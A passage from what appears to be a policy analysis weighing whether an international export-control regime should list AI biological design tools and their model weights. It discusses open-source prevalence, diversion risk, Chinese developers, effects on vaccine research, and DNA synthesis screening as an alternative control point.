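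The many other countries that copy the Group's lists would also adopt an entry, and their universities would learn that model weights can need a licence.

The strongest evidence against a control-list entry is that many of the tools are already public. Chan and colleagues cite a survey that found 1,107 AI-enabled biological tools from 76 countries, with almost as many released in 2023 and 2024 as in the four years before. Of the 57 highly advanced tools that the survey's researchers examined, 82.5 per cent had at least one open-source component, and 61.5 per cent of those they classed as potentially dangerous were fully open-source. The researchers found no correlation between a tool's potential for misuse and how easy it was to obtain, which suggests that developers were not holding back the riskier ones.

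These percentages come from a small sample, and the second could rest on as few as 13 tools. Even so, they imply that the public-domain exemption would put most of the worrying models outside a new entry from the day it took effect. But researchers can count only the tools they know about, so their figures are unlikely to include a private model trained on a company's secret toxin data, which an entry could cover.

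Biological models are also small and easy to copy. BIS warned about much larger models that if someone diverted a set of weights even once, it would be difficult to stop the weights from spreading worldwide, and it treated this as a reason to examine every license application closely. That reasoning applies to weights that only one company holds, but not to the many academic models whose developers routinely post them online and have no commercial reason to keep them private.

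Chinese developers are a further difficulty because China is outside the Group and many of them release open weights. If a British company turned away a customer in Brazil, the customer could look for a similar model in China. The United States tried to reach foreign models through its control over chips, but the Group has no comparable power. China Briefing's *China Technology Export Controls* (2026) reported in November that China had proposed export controls on technology in AI, biopharmaceuticals and solar energy. China would apply such controls by its own criteria, and it has no duty to consult the Group's members about a buyer they have refused.

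How much a listing would hinder medical research depends on its wording. An entry based on compute or on any data about a listed agent would require licences for vaccine research, and the delay would do the most harm during an outbreak, when laboratories in several countries need to share models within days. If the entry covered only models built to make listed agents more harmful, few medical researchers would need to apply. Participants could also exempt certain health uses, as BIS did for medical devices, though a model is easier to repurpose than a medical device.

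Some researchers would focus mainly on measures other than listing models. Chan and colleagues describe DNA synthesis as a critical control point because it turns a digital design into a physical molecule. They also want several layers of protection, and responsibilities that grow with a model's capabilities, because AI tools can help people get past the screening of DNA orders. *From Turing to Tomorrow* likewise proposes that Britain adopt defensive measures against the risks from biological design tools.

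Even without a new entry, participants could publish a short note on when model weights count as technology, which would fill part of the gap in guidance that Brockmann identified. The note would need consensus, but governments could use it without first changing their laws. It would give the British company the same answer from 42 governments about its toxin model, and it would not become outdated when developers found ways to train with less compute.
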